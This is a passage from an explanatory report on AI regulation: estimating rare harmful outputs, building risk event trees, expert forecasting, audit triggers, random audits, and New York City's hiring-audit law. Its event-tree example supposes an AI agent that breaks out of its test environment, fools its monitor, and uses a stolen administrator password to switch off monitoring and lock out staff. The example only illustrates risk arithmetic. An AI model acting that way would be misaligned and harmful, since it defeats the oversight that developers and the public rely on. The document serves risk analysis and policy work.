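A regulator could get better data by asking a model each question many times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 dangerous questions when they answered once. Over 10,000 attempts per question, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions and Qwen to 64%. The paper also describes a way to estimate such small probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.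 The probability of a harmful answer can depend heavily on a question's wording. Rephrasing one question about making someone feel inferior raised Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand.

A fair ranking therefore requires the same prompts for every model. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, compared 12 models this way on wasteful behavior, such as answers that run on far too long. They warn that their probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions and don't estimate how often the behavior will happen in deployment. The results changed substantially with the set of prompts, so a regulator should check whether a ranking stays similar across several sets.

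### Multiplying the steps to a catastrophe

A bad answer leads to harm only if someone acts on it and gets past other safeguards, so even a perfect forecast of bad answers isn't enough to predict harm. Engineers analyze such sequences with event trees, which start with something going wrong and branch at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. The chance of reaching the worst branch is the product of the chances of the steps leading to it.

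This tree has invented numbers for one developer in one year:

| Step | Chance, if the steps above have happened |
|---|---|
| An AI agent tries to break out of its test environment | 10% |
| The environment fails to contain it | 5% |
| Monitoring misses the escape | 10% |
| Staff fail to stop the agent before it causes a catastrophe | 20% |

The result is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20, or 0.01%, which is below the 0.02% at which an audit pays for itself.

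A fault tree traces a failure back to its possible causes and can supply the individual probabilities. Suppose monitoring misses an escape if the logs are switched off (2% chance) or the agent fools the monitor (8%). If these causes are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.98 × 0.92, or about 10%.

Shared causes of failure can make the tree misleading. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an agent attempting to escape has an administrator's password, which lets it open the environment, switch off the monitoring and lock out the staff. The chance of a catastrophe is then

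**0.10 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20) = 0.11%**

That is 11 times the original figure and well above the cutoff. Almost all of it comes from the password, which the original tree left out. The Fukushima disaster in 2011 had a shared cause of this kind. An earthquake cut the plant off from the power grid, the tsunami that followed knocked out nearly all of its backup diesel generators, and three reactors melted down.

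Errors in the estimates multiply too. If each of the four numbers in the table is typically off by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of 3^√4, or 9. The range around the original estimate of 0.01% then runs from about 0.001% to 0.09%, with the audit cutoff in the middle.

Rankings are less sensitive to these errors. If a second developer's monitoring misses 40% of escapes instead of 10%, and the other three numbers are the same for both developers, its risk is four times as high, whatever those numbers are. Shared causes also weaken this advantage. With the same 1% chance of a stolen password at both companies, the second developer's risk is 0.14%, only about 1.3 times the first's.

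### Expert judgment and conservative Bayesian inference

Most numbers in such a tree have to come from experts. Structured forecasting is meant to make their guesses more reliable. In the Delphi method, experts answer separately, read each other's reasons anonymously and then revise their answers. Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. If an expert gives ranges that should contain the truth 90% of the time, but only 10 of 20 do, that expert is overconfident and gets little weight.

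Cooke's method assumes that people who are good at questions with known answers are also good at estimating catastrophes. Nobody can test this assumption for AI yet, and experts disagree widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate among AI experts was a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters, who have an excellent record on short-term questions, was 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

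The space shuttle program shows that a bad risk estimate can go undetected through many successful flights. Before the Challenger disaster in 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while some engineers put it near 1 in 100. The 24 successful flights before the disaster couldn't show which estimate was right, since a run like that would happen 79% of the time (0.99^24) even if the engineers were right. The program ended with two losses in 135 flights.

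Ordinary Bayesian inference does little to narrow such disagreements when no catastrophe has happened. Suppose one expert's prior belief is equivalent to having seen one catastrophe in 100 developer-years, and another's to having seen one in 10,000. Adding the 45 developer-years of frontier AI without a catastrophe lowers the first expert's estimate to 1 in 145 (0.69%) and the second's to 1 in 10,045 (0.01%). The estimates started 100-fold apart and are still 69-fold apart.

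Littlewood and other software engineers later developed conservative Bayesian inference, which asks much less of the expert. The expert makes only one statement, such as being 90% confident that the yearly risk is at most 0.01%. The method then finds the least favorable beliefs that fit both this statement and the record. In this case the worst possibility is a 90% chance that the risk is exactly 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is about 2.3%, high enough to be dangerous but low enough to have plausibly gone unnoticed for 45 developer-years. The clean record reduces that 10% to 3.8%, so the expected risk for the next year is

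**0.962 × 0.01% + 0.038 × 2.3% ≈ 0.10%**

The same calculation with other levels of confidence gives very different results.

| Expert's confidence that the yearly risk is at most 0.01% | Worst-case expected risk after 45 clean developer-years |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.62% |
| 90% | 0.10% |
| 99% | 0.018% |

An audit is clearly worthwhile in the first two rows and not quite worthwhile in the third, although all three rows have the same record. Raising the expert's confidence from 90% to 99% has about the same effect as making the clean record ten times as long. The method makes conservative assumptions about everything the expert left open, but it uses the expert's stated confidence without testing it, so a NASA manager who was wrongly 99% confident in the shuttle would have got a reassuring answer.

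The next table sorts these kinds of evidence by what they can do for a regulator of frontier AI.

| Evidence | Can it rank systems or developers? | Can it estimate the absolute risk of a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Count of near misses | No, unless products, hazards and reporting are similar | No |
| Near misses weighted by how close they came | Yes, at least roughly | Not without a model of how AI accidents happen |
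| Benchmark score | Perhaps, until developers train for it | No |
| Replayed conversations | Yes, for common misbehavior | No; they can estimate only the rates of common misbehavior |
| Extreme value forecast | Yes, with the same prompts for every model and a large enough sample | No; it estimates the chance of a bad answer |
| Event and fault trees | Yes, if shared causes are included | Roughly, with errors of a factor of ten or more |
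| Structured expert forecast | Probably, though nobody can check it for catastrophes | Yes, but experts disagree widely |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | Hardly, because the ranking would mostly repeat the experts' beliefs | It gives an upper estimate that depends mainly on the expert's confidence |

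## Setting the rule and keeping it under test

A regulator who has tested several measures can combine them. In the earlier example of 200 apps, compute and use each flagged 40 apps but caught partly different harmful ones. Suppose 10 harmless apps were on both lists. Auditing every app flagged by either measure then takes 64 audits and catches 16 of the 20 harmful apps, while auditing only the apps flagged by both takes 16 audits and catches 6.

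### Combining measures

Splitting the apps into four groups shows where audits are worth their cost. The last two columns use the earlier cost rule, under which a $2 million audit is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 2%, and a $20 million audit if it is above 20%.

| Flagged by | Apps | Harmful | Share harmful | Worth $2 million each? | Worth $20 million each? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both measures | 16 | 6 | 38% | Yes | Yes |
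| Use only | 24 | 8 | 33% | Yes | Yes |
| Compute only | 24 | 2 | 8% | Yes | No |
| Neither | 136 | 4 | 3% | Yes | No |

If audits are expensive, the regulator should audit the top two groups. These are the 40 most-used apps, so compute adds nothing to the choice. If audits are cheap and there are auditors for more than 40 apps, the regulator should next audit the apps flagged by compute but not by usage. They are almost three times as likely to be harmful as the apps that neither measure flagged, though that estimate rests on two harmful apps. The "both" rule does badly in either case, because the apps it selects are hardly more likely to be harmful than the most-used apps in general, and it misses 14 of the 20 harmful ones.

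The heavier duties in California's SB 53 and the Illinois audit requirement apply only to companies above both a compute cutoff and a revenue cutoff. Requiring both is the right way to spare small companies. Requiring either one would cover companies that have never trained a model, such as supermarket chains. But adding a revenue condition can only reduce the number of companies covered, so it can't catch a dangerous developer that the compute cutoff misses.

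The EU's AI Act also lets the Commission designate a model below the compute cutoff. This lets the EU cover a dangerous model trained with relatively little compute, but only if officials notice the model and justify designating it. A sensible way to write a trigger is to join measures of different dangers with "or" and to use "and" only for exemptions.

Experts also tend to prefer several thresholds. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Having several thresholds with different purposes scored 1.13 on average, and having a single compute threshold scored −0.53. Using compute to pick out systems for further scrutiny scored 0.68, though private-sector participants leaned slightly against it (−0.17) while everyone else leaned in favor (0.79).

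These are opinions about thresholds for all kinds of safety measures, not just audits. Schuett and colleagues also never asked whether thresholds are a good idea, and they acknowledge that their survey may have implied that thresholds are.

### Review in tiers

A regulator can give different measures different jobs by putting them in sequence. One workable design has three tiers.

| Tier | Which systems enter | What happens |
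|---|---|---|
| Filter | All systems from developers above a low size limit | The developer reports training compute, number of users and what the system is allowed to do |
| Short review | Systems above the compute or user cutoff, systems involved in a serious incident, and a random sample of the rest | Outside reviewers spend a few weeks on capability tests and documents |
| Full audit | Systems whose review reveals dangerous abilities, weak safeguards or missing evidence | Auditors spend months examining the system and the company |

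Brundage and colleagues also match the depth of the audit to the developer. They define four levels of assurance and recommend the lightest for frontier AI generally. They suggest the second level as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art, because it relies less on those companies' own statements. The top two levels aren't feasible yet, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest.

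The drawback of tiers is that misses accumulate. If the filter catches a share s₁ of the harmful systems, the review catches s₂ of those that reach it, and the audit finds the problem in s₃ of those that remain, the whole process catches

**s₁ × s₂ × s₃**

Suppose the filter is the "either" rule, which catches 16 of the 20 harmful apps. The short review sends 14 of those 16 on to a full audit, and the auditors find the dangerous flaw in 12 of the 14. The three tiers together catch 0.80 × 0.875 × 0.857, or 60%, of the harmful apps. Each tier misses at most a fifth of the harmful apps that reach it, but together they miss 8 of the 20.

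Whether the short review is worth those extra misses depends on the price of a full audit. Suppose each review costs $200,000, and reviewers refer 14 harmful apps and 16 of the 48 harmless ones for a full audit. The regulator then needs 30 full audits instead of 64. If a full audit costs $20 million, this saves $667 million after paying for the reviews, compared with $200 million in avoidable losses from the two harmful apps that reviewers wrongly clear. If a full audit costs $2 million, the saving is only $55 million, and the regulator would do better to skip the review, provided there are enough auditors for all 64 apps.

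If the filter misses a system, reviewers and auditors can't correct the mistake, because they never see that system. This is why, under the design, a serious incident sends a system straight to review, whatever its compute or number of users. It's also one reason to review some systems at random.

### Random audits

If the tax office described at the beginning inspects only returns with high expenses, it will never learn how many plumbers leave cash jobs off their returns. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) deals with this problem by auditing a random sample of returns as well as the suspicious ones. The random audits supply data for the agency's risk score and show how much tax people fail to pay overall.

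Random audits can be expensive for an AI regulator with few auditors. Suppose the regulator audits the 40 most-used apps, then replaces 8 of them with 8 chosen at random from the other 160. If the skipped apps are as likely to be harmful as the rest of the 40, the regulator misses 2.8 harmful apps on average and finds 0.3 others. If auditing a harmful app averts $100 million in losses, the change costs about $250 million a year. The regulator also learns little in one year, because 8 random audits would find no harmful app 73% of the time.

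Making the random selection at the short review is much cheaper. Twenty random reviews cost $4 million and have a 56% chance of including at least one of the 6 harmful apps that the use trigger missed. Over three similar years, the chance rises to 91%. If none of those 60 reviews found a harmful app, the rule of three would put the share of unflagged apps that are harmful below about 5%, compared with 35% of the 40 most used. This assumes that a short review would reveal the danger, so auditors should examine a few of the randomly chosen apps in full to check what the reviewers overlook.

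Henderson and colleagues, who worked with the IRS, studied a way to avoid running two separate programs. Every return gets some chance of an audit, and the chance rises with its predicted risk. The agency weights each result by 1 divided by that return's chance of selection, so returns less likely to be selected count for more. In tests on IRS data, their method found about as much unpaid tax as the methods they compared it with and gave an unbiased estimate of the total.

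For the 200 apps, a regulator might always audit the 30 with the highest predicted risk, give the next 50 a 12% chance each and give the remaining 120 a 1-in-30 chance each. That makes 40 audits on average (30 + 6 + 4). One harmful app found in the last group would count as 30 harmful apps in the estimate, which is more than the true total of 20. The lowest chance shouldn't be so small that a single discovery can dominate the estimate.

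Random selection also gives companies below the cutoff a reason to be careful. Because they have done nothing to attract attention, it seems fair for the public to pay for their reviews.

### What a cutoff can show about audits

A service with 46 million users is much like one with 44 million, but if the cutoff is 45 million, only the larger one gets an audit. By comparing many such services, a regulator can estimate what audits achieve:

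**effect of an audit ≈ average harm just above the cutoff − average harm just below it**

Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It largely avoids the selection problem that biases a general comparison of audited and unaudited companies. The estimate applies only to companies near the cutoff, so it may not hold for the largest ones.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals, made such a comparison possible. Section 404 requires companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting and to have an outside auditor check them. US companies with a public float (the value of shares held by outside investors) below $75 million could delay compliance. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies on either side of that cutoff. Those that had to comply reported their earnings more conservatively,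 which suggests that the rule restrained optimistic accounting. But compliance was expensive and, on balance, lowered the market value of small companies. Market value leaves out benefits to people who don't own the shares, and they would receive most of the benefit from AI audits.

Some companies avoided the audit by staying small. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that companies under the cutoff invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares that outsiders held. They also announced more bad news and reported lower earnings, both of which tend to hold down the share price.

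This kind of avoidance weakens the trigger and also spoils the comparison, because the companies just below the cutoff are no longer like those just above it. Iliev dealt with this by sorting companies by their public float in 2002, before they had much reason to manipulate it. An AI regulator could likewise sort companies using figures from before it announced the rule.

Counting the companies just below and just above the cutoff can reveal avoidance. If nobody manipulates the measure, the two counts should be about equal, and a split as uneven as 30 below and 10 above would occur only about 0.2% of the time. A compute cutoff is particularly easy to avoid. A developer that planned a training run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could stop at 9.9 × 10^25 and avoid the American laws while giving up only 6% of the compute. Tiers reduce the incentive to do this, because crossing the cutoff leads to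 a short review and not directly to a full audit.

The comparison also requires many harms near the cutoff. If audits halved the rate of harm, a regulator would need about 70 for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If audits reduced the rate by 9%, as workplace inspections did, it would need about 3,500. The comparison might be possible for fraud or discrimination by popular apps, but catastrophes are too rare, and few frontier models are close to any cutoff.

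### When employers decide whether they are covered

A company can avoid an audit even more easily if it decides for itself whether the rule applies. New York City's Local Law 144 is the rule behind the "null compliance" that the California Report mentions. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

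The trigger is whether the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, it does if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different obligations, depending on how their recruiters treat the score, which outsiders can't see.

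Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, sent 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may have broken the law, had no tool that it covers, or decided that theirs wasn't covered. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 thought the law didn't apply to them. One company used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City.

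The published audits are also a poor sample. They report impact ratios, which divide one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination, and only 9 of the 386 published ratios were that low. But auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail this test. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad result, because it could be used against them in a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost far more than the city's maximum fine of $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from these reports whether the law has reduced discrimination.

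Enforcement did little to fill the gap. The city relied on complaints, but applicants seldom know that software has scored them. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, testified that it had received few complaints and was taking an "education-first approach". In December 2025, the State Comptroller called the enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. A trigger's record can therefore show few problems because reviewers missed them.

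The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In September 2026 it announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). Better enforcement will have limited effect if the trigger still depends on how an employer describes its own hiring process.

A better rule would use facts that an outsider can check, such as whether an employer above a certain size has bought software that scores applicants. Every employer of that size would file a short statement, including those that claim to be exempt, and the city would check some of the exemptions at random. The city would then know how many employers the law covers, a number that Wright and colleagues couldn't find. Connecticut's new law borrows from New York's but requires notices to applicants and employees instead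 of audits, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Notices are an easier requirement to comply with, but they will produce even less evidence about which tools discriminate.

### A schedule for reviews

A trigger needs regular reviews because systems, users and companies' behavior change. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, "future-proof" meant frequently updated, and the statement that thresholds should be future-proof scored 1.47, among the highest of all 98 statements. If the regulator announces in advance which results will lead to which changes, it's harder for a company or a minister to argue for a convenient exception later.

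To make the reviews possible, the regulator should publish a table every year. It should give the number of systems that could have been flagged, the number flagged by each measure, and the number audited because of the trigger, because of an incident or at random. For each of these groups, the table should include the amount of use and the number of harmful systems found. It should also show how many companies claimed an exemption, how many were just above the cutoff and how many were just below it. The regulator can publish all of this without naming any company. New York City doesn't keep a central collection of its bias audits, so 155 students had to search for them.

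| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The lowest-ranked systems that the trigger flags are too safe for audits to pay | Raise the cutoff |
| Random reviews find enough harm just below the cutoff for audits there to pay | Lower the cutoff |
| Another measure catches clearly more harmful systems with the same number of audits | Replace the measure |
| Random reviews find as much harm among unflagged systems as among flagged ones | Replace the measure |
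| Companies cluster just below the cutoff | Add a second measure or make the duties increase more gradually |
| A new kind of harm appears that the measure was never meant to catch | Add a separate trigger |

The cutoff should depend on the systems closest to it, not on the average flagged system. Suppose an audit costs $20 million and pays for itself when the chance of harm is above 20%, and that 14 of the 40 most-used apps are harmful. The overall rate of 35% is well above 20%, but if 13 of the 14 are in the top 30, the rate in the bottom 10 is only 10%. Leaving out those 10 would save $200 million in audits and give up $100 million in averted losses. One year's count could easily mislead, because 10 apps with a true rate of 20% would include at most one harmful app 38% of the time. If the pattern held for three years, with 3 harmful apps out of 30, the chance of a count that low would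 fall to 12%. That still isn't proof by the usual standard, but a regulator can act on it when the change can be reversed a year later.

Changing the measure takes more evidence than changing the cutoff, because developers have to learn new rules and the regulator has to collect new data. In the example, a fairly reliable comparison of compute and use required about 40 harmful apps, or two years of records. A regulator could therefore review the cutoff every year and the measure every two years. A compute cutoff may need more frequent review, which is why the Joint Research Centre study recommends reviewing it twice a year.

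There won't be 40 catastrophes to count, so a count can't settle whether to replace the measure. A panel would have to weigh near misses, capability tests and whatever random audits have found, and publish its reasons. It would help if the trigger expired after a few years unless the legislature renewed it, since otherwise a cutoff can stay in force just because nobody has evidence against it. A single disaster should prompt an immediate review but not an automatic change, because one event is weak evidence of whether a measure works.

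The survey's participants strongly opposed letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and mildly opposed leaving it to governments alone (−0.42). They favored panels that include both, along with academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). They strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54). Including companies on a panel doesn't remove those conflicts, so the panel should only advise on thresholds.

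The legislature should name the harms and say how bad it is to miss one, because how much to spend to prevent a death is a political question. The regulator can then move the cutoff without a new law, as the European Commission already can. Statisticians who don't work for the audit program should run the tests, because its managers will want it to look successful. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that Sarbanes-Oxley created to oversee the accounting firms that audit public companies. It could require auditors to record their findings in the same way, so that developers don't look worse just because their auditor is strict.

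When the regulator replaces a measure, it should keep recording the old one for at least two more years. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether the new measure catches more harmful systems than the old one would have.
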